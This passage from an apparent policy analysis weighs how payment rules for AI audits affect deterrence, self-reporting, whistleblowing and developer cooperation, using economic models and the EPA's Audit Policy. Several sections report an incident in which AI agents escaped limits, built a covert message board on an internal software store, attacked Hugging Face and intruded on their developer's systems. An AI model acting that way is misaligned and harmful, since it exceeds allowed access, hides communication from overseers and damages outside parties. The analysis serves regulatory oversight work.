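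Border and Sobel also assume that the authority keeps its promises, which they recognise is a strong assumption. An authority that has paid for an audit would rather not pay a rebate as well. Border and Sobel compare it to brigands demanding tribute from a village, who would struggle to convince the villagers that they would inspect a house and leave with nothing. A regulator that paid refunds from its own budget would be tempted to call a doubtful audit inconclusive. If developers expected that, they would treat a pay-unless-cleared rule as a company-pays rule, and most of the benefit of the refund would disappear. An appeals panel and a separate budget for refunds would make the promise more credible.

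### What lawsuits suggest

Courts face a similar problem when they decide who pays the legal costs of a lawsuit. *Fee Shifting and Predictability of Law* (Hylton, 1995) compares three rules. Under the American rule, each side pays its own costs. Under the British rule, the loser also pays the winner's costs. Under the pro-plaintiff rule, a defendant who loses also pays the plaintiff's costs, but a defendant who wins gets nothing back.

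If the regulator is the plaintiff and the audit is its main legal cost, the American rule resembles a public-pays rule and the pro-plaintiff rule resembles a finding-based rule. The British rule resembles a finding-based rule that also reimburses a winning developer for its lawyers and staff time. No common litigation rule resembles the pay-unless-cleared rule, since a plaintiff who proves nothing loses and usually cannot make the defendant pay its costs.

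Hylton reported having shown in 1993 that the pro-plaintiff rule encouraged compliance the most. Hylton (2000), in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, reached a different conclusion with a new model. In this model, potential injurers choose whether to take care, victims do not know what they chose, and courts sometimes make mistakes. In the simulations, the chance of an accident is 75% without care and 25% with it. The British rule produced the most compliance because it created the widest gap between what guilty and innocent defendants expected to pay.

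That gap is the deterrent in the audit model. Hylton's set-up also suits AI incidents, because a developer can be careless without wanting or expecting its agents to attack anyone. Careful developers will have some incidents too, so incidents are an imperfect trigger for audits.

The British rule might not be the stronger deterrent if a regulator applied it to audits. Suppose an audit costs the developer $1 million in lawyers and staff time, in addition to the auditors' $2 million. If the government refunded the developer's $1 million whenever the auditors failed to find a breach, 12% of violators would collect the refund, compared with 9.5% of compliant developers, which would weaken the deterrent by $25,000. Refunding only the developers that the auditors cleared would strengthen it by $50,000. Whether an inconclusive audit counts as a win for the developer therefore matters more than the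 choice between the American and British rules.

In *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, a survey of this literature, Katz (1998) concluded that theory cannot establish in general whether the British or the American rule does more for compliance. If courts never made mistakes, the British rule would look attractive because it would protect the innocent and let victims sue even over small harms. When courts do make mistakes, the answer depends on details such as whether taking care prevents accidents or only makes them less severe. Katz doubted that courts or legislatures could apply the results to particular kinds of case. Hylton's pro-plaintiff result also depended on assuming that victims could do nothing to reduce the cost of accidents.

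Katz also points out that making the loser pay encourages both sides to spend more on the dispute, because more money is at stake and a party that expects to win expects the other side to cover its costs. In the audit example, a finding of breach costs the developer $1 million under a public-pays rule and $3 million under a finding-based rule, so the developer has three times as much money at stake in contesting it.

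Hylton wrote in the *Vanderbilt Law Review* that "not a shred of empirical evidence" existed on how fee-shifting rules affect compliance, and doubted that it ever would, given the cost of the experiments. The ranking of payment rules for AI audits rests on the same kind of largely untested theory, and nobody knows the audit rates or how often auditors would be wrong.

### How the bill compares with a developer's revenue

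The amounts in the example are small for a frontier developer. The smallest company that could face an ad hoc assessment under the FRONTIER Act would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day. For that company:

| Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|
| Fine and audit bill after a finding of breach, $3 million | 16 hours |
| Deterrent under the pay-unless-cleared rule, $975,000 | 5 hours |
| Gap between the pay-unless-cleared and public-pays rules, $700,000 | under 4 hours |
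| Gap between the pay-unless-cleared and company-pays rules, $100,000 | about half an hour |

A developer with ten times the revenue would earn each amount in a tenth of the time. The pay-unless-cleared rule would have a larger effect if the audit were larger. If the audit cost $20 million, the rule would add $7 million to the deterrent, but that is only about a day and a half of revenue for the smallest company covered.

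The payment rule can change a developer's decision only if the gain from the violation is between $275,000 and $975,000. Skipping a $500,000 safety test, for example, would be profitable under the public-pays rule but not under the other three. Releasing a model two weeks early would usually bring in far more. If the new model accounted for a tenth of the smallest company's revenue, the extra two weeks would bring in $6.4 million, and none of the four rules would come close to making the violation unprofitable.

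By the same arithmetic, a compliant developer of that size would earn enough to cover its expected audit bill of $200,000 in about an hour. The bill may still be unfair, but it is unlikely to discourage the company from doing useful research, which weakens one objection to the company-pays rule.

The payment rule matters most when fines are low. The next table uses the same audit rates, results and $2 million audit cost, and changes only the fine.

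| Fine for a breach | Deterrent, public-pays | Deterrent, pay-unless-cleared | Share due to the payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, Illinois maximum for a first violation | $0.275 million | $0.975 million | 72% |
| $3 million, Illinois maximum for a later violation | $0.825 million | $1.525 million | 46% |
| $30 million, thirty daily violations at the FRONTIER Act's maximum | $8.25 million | $8.95 million | 8% |
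| $50 million, 3% of yearly turnover for the smallest company above | $13.75 million | $14.45 million | 5% |

The last row uses the percentage in the EU's AI Act. These are maximum fines. A regulator may well impose less, and the payment rule would then matter more.

Audits in other fields usually cost much less than they bring in. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the IRS's audits in the 1980s mostly cost between 20% and 35% of the extra tax they produced, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission spent about 10% of what it recovered for fraud. In Illinois, by contrast, a $2 million audit could plausibly lead to a $1 million fine. The audit bill would then be the larger penalty, even if legislators saw it only as a way to recover costs.

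### Delay and disclosure

A delayed release would probably deter a large developer more than the audit bill. Suppose an audit delays a new model by one week, and the model would bring in $3.2 million a week, a tenth of the smallest company's revenue. A violator is 30 percentage points more likely to be audited than a compliant developer, so the delay adds about $960,000 to the deterrent under every payment rule. That is nearly as much as the fine and the audit bill together add under the pay-unless-cleared rule.

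However, the delay also costs the compliant developer an average of $320,000, more than its audit bill under any of the rules.

The regulator could make the delay depend on the result by holding the model back for four weeks unless the auditors cleared the developer. The delay would then work like a very large pay-unless-cleared bill. Each delay would cost the developer $12.8 million, and the rule would add about $4.5 million to the deterrent while costing a compliant developer an average of $380,000. This would be a much stronger incentive than any invoice, but it has the same weakness as the pay-unless-cleared rule, because compliant developers would often have to wait the full four weeks if auditors could rarely clear anyone.

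The effect of disclosure depends mostly on the audit's result, because a published finding of breach does more harm than a published clearance. If lost customers reduced the company's yearly revenue by 0.5%, it would lose $8.3 million. A violation raises the chance of a finding by 27.5 percentage points, so this expected loss would add $2.3 million to the deterrent. The 0.5% is a guess, since some business customers might leave but others may have no better model to switch to. Damages in any lawsuits that followed could be much larger than the lost sales.

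These estimates suggest that delay and disclosure deter a frontier developer more than the cost of the audit does, whoever pays it. Delay and disclosure depend on the regulator holding models back and publishing its findings, and a law could require neither. The cost of the audit matters much more to a small developer than to a frontier developer.

A financial penalty cannot deter a company by more than the company can pay. Polinsky and Shavell's formula therefore stops working when the right fine would exceed the offender's wealth, and an AI catastrophe could easily cause more harm than any developer could pay for. If a fine already takes everything a developer has, also charging it for the audit adds no deterrence. The only way to strengthen the financial deterrent in that case is to catch more violators.

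Auditing a larger share of violators also helps deter smaller violations. In the original example, raising that share from 40% to 50% adds $260,000 to the deterrent under the pay-unless-cleared rule, more than twice the benefit of choosing that rule over the company-pays rule. With a $30 million fine, the same increase adds $2.3 million. But the payment rule may change how many violations the regulator hears about, since a developer that expects a large bill has a reason to keep an incident quiet.

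## How the rule affects the choice to report one's own failures

A developer usually learns of its own failures before anyone else does. If it reports one, the regulator may order a for-cause audit, and under most payment rules the developer could have to pay for it, which gives it a financial reason not to report.

### What it costs to stay silent

Suppose a developer has broken a rule and the figures from the earlier example apply: a 40% chance of an audit, a 70% chance that an audit finds the breach, a $2 million audit and a $1 million fine. Suppose also that reporting the breach always leads to an audit that confirms it.

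| Rule | Violator stays silent (expected cost) | Violator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Public-pays | $280,000 | $1 million |
| Finding-based | $840,000 | $3 million |
| Company-pays | $1.08 million | $3 million |
| Pay-unless-cleared | $1.04 million | $3 million |

Under all four rules, staying silent is cheaper for a developer than reporting its own failure. Under the three rules that charge the developer for the audit, this would hold even if the regulator forgave the fine, because a developer that reported would still owe $2 million for the audit. To make reporting as cheap as silence, the regulator would have to cut the reporting developer's total cost by 72% under the finding-based rule, 65% under the pay-unless-cleared rule and 64% under the company-pays rule. The cut would also be 72% under the public-pays rule, but it would have to come entirely from the fine because the developer has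 no audit bill.

The regulator could instead waive the audit bill and keep the fine, so that a reporter pays $1 million. Reporting then costs $80,000 less than silence under the company-pays rule and $40,000 less under the pay-unless-cleared rule. Under the finding-based rule, silence still costs $160,000 less than reporting, because a silent violator pays nothing when the auditors miss the breach. A waiver for reporters is worth more under rules that charge silent violators more.

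These margins are thin and depend on how likely the developer thinks an audit is. If a violator that reports itself still pays the fine but not the audit bill, it would report only if it put the chance of an audit at 37% or more under the company-pays rule, 38% under the pay-unless-cleared rule and 48% under the finding-based rule. Under the public-pays rule it would never report, since an audit, even if certain to happen, has a 30% chance of missing the breach.

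Reporting can also be expensive for a developer that has done nothing wrong. A careful company may still lose control of an agent and want to tell the regulator. At the example's error rates (5% wrongly found in breach, 25% inconclusive), a compliant developer that reports should expect to pay:

- $2.05 million under the company-pays rule
- $650,000 under the pay-unless-cleared rule
- $150,000 under the finding-based rule
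- $50,000 under the public-pays rule

Under the company-pays rule, a developer that kept quiet about a failure would expect to pay about a tenth as much as one that reported it, or somewhat more if the incident itself made an audit more likely. This makes the rule the worst of the four for developers that report their own failures, unless the regulator exempts them from it. Waiving their audit bill would reduce the cost of reporting to $50,000 under every rule.

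### Relief that leaves deterrence alone

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that forgiving part of a penalty need not mean going easy on violators. In their model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller penalty for certain, and the authority does not examine them.

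Someone who stays silent expects to pay *p* × *s*, where *s* is the full penalty and *p* is the chance of paying it. If the authority charges people who confess exactly that amount, they lose nothing by confessing, and they have no more incentive to commit the act because its expected cost is unchanged. This requires reducing the penalty by *s*(1 − *p*). Under the finding-based rule, *s* is $3 million and *p* is 28%, so the reduction is $2.16 million and the reporter pays $840,000.

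Under the same formula, relief should shrink as evidence builds up. If the regulator already had enough evidence to make a finding of breach 90% likely, the reduction should be only $300,000. A developer that reports on the day its monitoring tool raises an alert should get a much larger reduction than one that waits until a journalist asks about the failure.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority saves money because it need not examine people who confess. That saving may not carry over to AI, where a report would start an audit instead of replacing one. If every violator reported and the regulator audited each in full, audits would cost $2 million per violator, compared with an average of $800,000 when violators stay silent. Spending would rise unless reports cut the cost of each audit by at least 60%. They might do so if developers handed over their logs and explained what had happened.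 But when OpenAI requested an inquiry into itself, incomplete data still turned one planned visit into three.

Reporting a failure has other benefits. Kaplow and Shavell mention that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and a prompt report of an agent's escape might let other developers fix the same weakness. Reporting also replaces a gamble with a fixed payment, which people who dislike risk prefer.

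When Kaplow and Shavell allowed for mistaken findings, they noticed that if the relief for confessing is good enough that every guilty person confesses, everyone the authority punishes after an examination is innocent. Applied to audits, this would mean that every developer that stayed silent and paid for an audit under a company-pays rule had complied. Relief for reporters therefore strengthens the case for refunding developers that auditors clear.

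In practice some violators would stay silent anyway. Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons: the relief offered may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or the chance of it, some do not know what they have done, and some know they are unlikely to get caught. Under the pay-unless-cleared rule, a violator that put its chance of an audit at 10% would expect to pay only $260,000 if it stayed silent. Relief generous enough to persuade that violator to report would be far too generous for the others, and would cut the deterrent by about three-quarters.

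### Developers that stop looking

A company can report only what it knows. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how Coors, the American brewer, reviewed the emissions from its plant in Golden, Colorado, found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol, and disclosed this. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never have known about without the company's review.

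Pfaff and Sanchirico separate the decision to look for a problem from the decision to fix it. A fine that leads a company to fix a known problem may not lead it to look for one. In one of their examples, the regulator has a 15% chance of detecting a harm if the company has not investigated it and a 30% chance if it has, because investigations leave documents and prompt tips. Suppose the harm is $3 million and the repair costs $2 million (invented figures). With a $10 million fine, a company that has investigated expects to pay $3 million if it does nothing. This equals the harm, so the company has the right incentive to make the repair. A company that has not investigated expects to pay only $1.5 million, so it would rather risk the fine than pay for an investigation and a $2 million repair, even though society would gain up to $1 million if it investigated and made the repair.

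Pfaff and Sanchirico would fix this by setting a higher fine for companies that did not investigate, in this case $20 million, so that both kinds of company expect to pay $3 million. They also propose three substitutes, because regulators can rarely see how hard a company looked.

A regulator could base the fine on how it found out about the violation. In one article's example, revealing documents play a part in 70% of detections at companies that investigated and 20% at companies that did not. If the harm is $3 million, a fine of $4 million when there was a revealing document and $24 million when there was not would make the expected fine equal the harm for both kinds of company. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the calculation works only if it is one and a third times the harm.) An AI regulator could similarly charge less for an audit when the evidence of a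 breach came from the developer's own monitoring, since a developer that never looked would have no monitoring logs.

Another option is to add a penalty when the regulator finds a problem that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. For AI, that could mean charging the developer for the full audit when the fault was cheap to fix and ordinary monitoring would have revealed it.

The remaining substitute is a discount for companies that disclose their own failures. Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of it because a company might confess to small failures to draw attention away from large ones. They add that the regulator must still keep investigators ready, or its threat against companies that stay silent will not be credible.

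An audit bill makes the problem worse for AI developers. Suppose a developer notices one reportable incident a year and better monitoring would detect three (these figures are also invented). Under a company-pays rule with no relief, the two extra reports would cost it $4 million a year in audits, on top of the price of the monitoring. It might well decide not to improve its monitoring.

### What happened when the EPA offered relief

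The EPA has run the best-known scheme of this kind, its Audit Policy, since 1995. A company that finds a violation and reports it can escape the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA removes all of that part if the company meets nine conditions, and 75% if it meets all of them except having found the violation through a systematic process such as an internal audit. Among the other conditions:

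- The company reports in writing within 21 days of discovery, and before a regulator would probably have found out.
- It corrects the violation, in most cases within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent another.
- The same or a closely related violation has not happened at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm or risk imminent and substantial danger.

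The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), the agency seeks nothing more in the vast majority of cases, and may waive even that amount if it is insignificant.

Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007). Toffel and Short found that regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, then gave less attention to facilities that had reported, especially those with good records, and that the reporting facilities' compliance improved. That is encouraging, but reporting was voluntary, and companies that were already cleaning up may have been more willing to report.

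What companies report matters as much as how many report. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were minor compared with those the EPA uncovered itself. The explanation, as Toffel and Short summarise it, is that the policy is a "bad deal" for companies with significant violations to report.

If a regulator waived the audit bill and the fine for AI developers that reported a violation and paid back what they gained from it, the offer would mostly attract companies that broke a rule by mistake or have become more afraid of getting caught. A developer that skipped a $500,000 safety test would pay $500,000 if it reported, while staying silent would cost it $1.04 million under the pay-unless-cleared rule. But a developer that had compared these costs beforehand would not have skipped the test. A developer that gained $3 million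 from an early release would have to give up $3 million to report, so it would stay silent.

Researchers disagree about how much that fear matters. Toffel and Short cite their own companion study, in which facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, but large companies used it more than small ones. The comparison group contained only known violators, so the study cannot show what leads a company to report a violation that nobody would otherwise have found.

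Relief can also be too generous. Several US states offered more of it than the EPA did. Guerrero and Innes studied industries state by state, using data from 1989 to 2003, and found that limited immunity and laws that kept internal audits confidential tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement activity. Sweeping immunity raised pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it.

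All of this evidence concerns relief from penalties. Nobody has tested the effect of relief from an audit bill, which a company can owe even when it has complied.

### When the law requires a report

AI developers will often have no legal choice about reporting. Illinois requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the same. New York also allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer covered by all of these laws would in practice have to meet the shortest deadline, at least for incidents that every definition covers.

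Under a duty to report, a developer that does not report a breach commits a second violation. In the example, auditors who found the breach would also find that the developer had failed to report it. If Illinois then fined the developer another $1 million, staying silent would cost an extra $280,000 on average, or $1.32 million in total under the pay-unless-cleared rule. Reporting would still cost $3 million. The duty would work much better if developers that reported their own breaches did not have to pay for the audit. Reporting would then cost $1 million, while staying silent would cost at least $1.12 million under any of the three rules that charge the developer.

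At the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day, staying silent would cost a developer more than reporting once the report was about a week overdue, even if reporting brought no relief. A compulsory reporting system can therefore work without a waiver if it imposes heavy daily fines, but probably not if it imposes only a single modest fine.

But compulsory reporting leaves gaps. A developer that skips a promised test breaks its own framework but doesn't have to report it, because skipping the test isn't an incident. In Illinois, developers also don't have to report a loss of control that hurts nobody. The deadline starts only when the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, which gives developers a reason to investigate slowly or not at all. The EPA's 21-day deadline starts when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for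 believing that a violation may have occurred. A similar definition for AI developers would start the deadline when an engineer had good reason to take an alert seriously.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, while allowing reports from the public to be ignored. Its sections on reporting and assessment offer no relief to a developer that comes forward, but they do keep its report confidential, which reduces the damage to its reputation.

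A short deadline gives the regulator early warning, but if relief depends on meeting it, it is a bad test of good faith. The EPA at first gave companies 10 days to disclose. Of its first 274 disclosures, 53 were late, and about half of those met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. The EPA then extended the deadline to 21 days. An AI law could keep the 72-hour deadline for a brief first notice and allow two or three weeks for the details. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers amend their reports.

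### Whistleblowers

An employee can trigger a for-cause audit by going to the regulator, so staying silent about a violation becomes riskier for the company with each employee who knows about it.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases spanned 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least two-thirds made their first tip within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

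Suppose nine people at a developer know about a violation and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the regulator (invented figures). The chance that at least one does so is 37%. If a tip always leads to an audit, the violator's chance of being audited rises from 40% to about 62%. Staying silent then costs the developer about $1.3 million on average under the finding-based rule, and more under the company-pays and pay-unless-cleared rules. If a developer that reports itself is excused from the audit bill but still pays the fine, reporting costs less than silence under all three rules.

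The 5% may be too high. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. The sample also leaves out people who never spoke up or were ignored, and it favours famous cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often employees report what they know. Beri and Baker recommend protection from retaliation, anonymous tips and a reward at least as large as the 10–30% of the penalty that US financial regulators pay. On a $1 million fine, that would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for someone risking a career at a leading AI company. If the law counted the $2 million audit bill as part of the penalty, the reward would be $300,000 to $900,000.

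Employees seem unlikely to keep quiet to save their employer the cost of an audit. Concern about the effect on the organisation was clearly a factor for only two of the 30 whistleblowers.

False tips are a bigger worry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the year to September 2024 and rewarded 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. Unrewarded tips were not necessarily false, but a regulator that audited a developer after every tip would audit many compliant developers, so it needs to check each tip first.

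Relief for developers that report their own failures can work together with protection for whistleblowers. When an employee raises a problem internally first, the developer has a chance to report it and qualify for relief. Once the employee has gone to the regulator, the developer's report is less valuable, so by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning it should earn less relief. A developer that retaliated against the employee should get no relief.

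### Choosing the relief

A legislature could waive the whole audit bill for developers that report promptly, offer them a discount, or limit relief to a developer's first incident. The table compares several of these options for a violator under the pay-unless-cleared rule, where staying silent costs $1.04 million. The deterrent is the least a violator can expect to pay minus the $65,000 a compliant developer expects to pay.

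| Relief for a developer that reports | Violator pays if it reports | Does it report? | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | No | $975,000 |
| Half the audit bill | $2 million | No | $975,000 |
| The whole audit bill | $1 million | Yes | $935,000 |
| 75% off the bill and the fine | $750,000 | Yes | $685,000 |
| The whole bill and the whole fine | Nothing | Yes | None |

A discount on the audit bill alone would have to reach 98% before a developer gained by reporting its own failure, so the legislature might as well waive the bill. Waiving it would reduce deterrence by only $40,000, because the developer would still pay the fine. A discount of about 65% on the bill and the fine together would also work. Forgiving both entirely would leave a violator that reports better off than a compliant developer, which auditors might wrongly find in breach.

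If the bill is waived, the public or the industry pays for the audit, depending on how it is funded, but the regulator learns about violations that it would otherwise usually miss. The waiver also helps compliant developers that report accidents, and it doesn't weaken deterrence in their case because they broke no rules.

The EPA's approach, which denies relief only for repeats of the same or a closely related violation, suits AI better than relief for a first incident only. Under the EPA's approach, a developer whose agents twice escaped through the same unpatched flaw would pay for the second audit, while one that reported two unrelated failures would not. Limiting relief to a first incident would be simple, and it would stop a careless developer from avoiding the bill for every audit by reporting each failure. But METR has already documented 44 incidents across the major developers, so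 most of them could use up their relief quickly. A violator would then face the $3 million cost of reporting again, and would have a strong reason to keep the next incident quiet.

Another of the EPA's conditions would cause trouble. The agency does not reward companies for finding violations through monitoring that the law already requires. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to plan how to identify critical safety incidents, so the same exclusion might deny them a reward for the reports those plans are meant to produce.

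The EPA also refuses relief after serious harm. The same rule for AI would exclude many of the incidents most likely to lead to a for-cause audit, but it would discourage fewer reports than that suggests. When agents break into another company, the victim may well publish the attack, as Hugging Face did, so the developer may be unable to keep it secret. Relief matters most for failures with no outside victim, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but stays within the developer's own network.

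## How the rule affects cooperation during the audit

Auditors depend on the developer for almost everything they examine. The developer holds the logs, employs the witnesses and usually runs the model that the auditors want to test. The payment rule affects how much the developer gains or loses by cooperating.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose a regulator sends five auditors who cost $100,000 a week in total. Under a company-pays rule with hourly billing, a developer that takes four weeks to produce its logs pays $400,000 for auditors who are waiting, so it has a reason to produce them quickly. But it also has a reason to seek a narrower audit. If one question would take three weeks to answer, persuading the regulator to drop it saves the developer $300,000 and removes the risk that the auditors find a breach there.

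With a fixed fee, the auditors would bear the cost of delays, so the developer would lose nothing by being slow. The auditors, like the developer, would prefer fewer questions.

Delay also costs the developer nothing under a public-pays rule. If the regulator's $1 million budget covers ten weeks of auditing, a four-week wait for the logs leaves only six weeks for the investigation. The regulator could reassign the auditors during the wait, but a small agency may have no other cases.

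The finding-based rule has the same weakness, but a violator that holds out until the budget runs out avoids the audit bill as well as the fine. The table uses the earlier example of a $2 million audit and a $1 million fine to show how much a developer saves if it can change the result.

| Rule | From inconclusive to cleared | From breach found to inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Public-pays | $0 | $1 million |
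| Finding-based | $0 | $3 million |
| Company-pays | $0 | $1 million |
| Pay-unless-cleared | $2 million | $1 million |

Only the pay-unless-cleared rule saves a developer money for turning an inconclusive audit into a clearance. A developer that complied and can prove it saves $2 million by searching its archives and making its engineers available, but a developer can also save that amount by leaving out the one record that raises doubts. The last column shows the reward for hiding proof of a breach, which is three times as large under the finding-based rule as under the others.

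Auditors can sometimes catch an omission by checking one set of records against another. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate, and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their final dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not have revealed anything missing from both.

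A frontier developer would hardly hurry, or argue over the audit's scope, to save $100,000 in fees. It might still want a narrow scope to protect trade secrets or limit its legal liability. The OpenAI inquiry helps separate these motives from the wish to save money, because OpenAI paid the investigators no fee.

### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

OpenAI chose the period that the inquiry covered. It said the period started on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the internal software store that the agents turned into a message board. The period ended on July 13, with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but the inquiry's scope did not allow the investigators to check the start date.

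The scope also left out the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked.

OpenAI gave the investigators generous access to transcripts and computing. But they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and they had to request datasets instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that outside researchers in such investigations run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data, which could take weeks or months.

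OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They could still tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also gave feedback on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

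METR depends on good relationships with developers, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

Critics said that an inquiry on these terms could not be fully independent. A company that can cut text from a report, and can decline to invite the same people next time, has influence over the report even if it never makes a threat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the inquiry "not exactly a complete study", citing the short time on site and the heavy reliance on AI agents for analysis. Wijk and colleagues had already addressed some of these criticisms, arguing that bringing in outsiders early, while the company is still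 investigating, is very valuable, and that the exercise set an "excellent precedent".

Without the inquiry, the public would have had to rely on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, the companies involved. But a regulator would also want to know whether the safeguards had failed, which the inquiry did not cover.

None of these limits saved OpenAI any audit fees, so changing who paid the investigators would probably not have removed the limits. A legal order could have removed them, because the regulator would have set the dates and the questions, and the company could not have refused the next audit. But people tend to be less forthcoming under compulsion. OpenAI's researchers answered questions at short notice during a busy period, whereas a company responding to an order might let its lawyers decide what to hand over.

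### Embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators got better terms during 2026. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post in which METR (2026) described its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research piloted an embedded assessment of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They had access to internal code and documents, with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose redactions independently, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

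Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, went much further. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was withheld. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

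Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November are narrower. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at the company for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from them if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable.

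Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

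One of Apollo's terms with OpenAI would be worth copying into an audit order because it lets a developer keep a matter confidential but not hide that it did so. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

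METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, so a difference in who paid cannot explain why it got much better terms at Anthropic in October than at OpenAI in June. Differences between the companies and public pressure after the attack on Hugging Face may each be part of the reason.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry.

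Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

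OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust", and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. METR declined to comment. Nothing either side has made public settles the dispute.

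Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make later audits harder. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer with those fears may well refer an auditor's question to a lawyer, and the delay would add to the bill for whoever is paying the auditors.

An audit order could protect staff by naming the people who may talk to the auditors and stating what they may share. It could also require the developer to give the regulator written reasons if it dismisses any of them during the audit or in the following year. Under such an order, OpenAI could still have dismissed Korbak for leaking secrets, but it would have had to tell the regulator what he had leaked.

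### Making obstruction expensive

A legislature could make who pays depend on the developer's behavior during the audit as well as the result. The oil royalty rule mentioned earlier already works against a company that fails to hand over documents. In the simplest version for AI, a developer that obstructed the auditors would lose its refund whatever they found. It would pay for the audit even if it was cleared under a pay-unless-cleared rule, or if the auditors found no breach under a finding-based rule.

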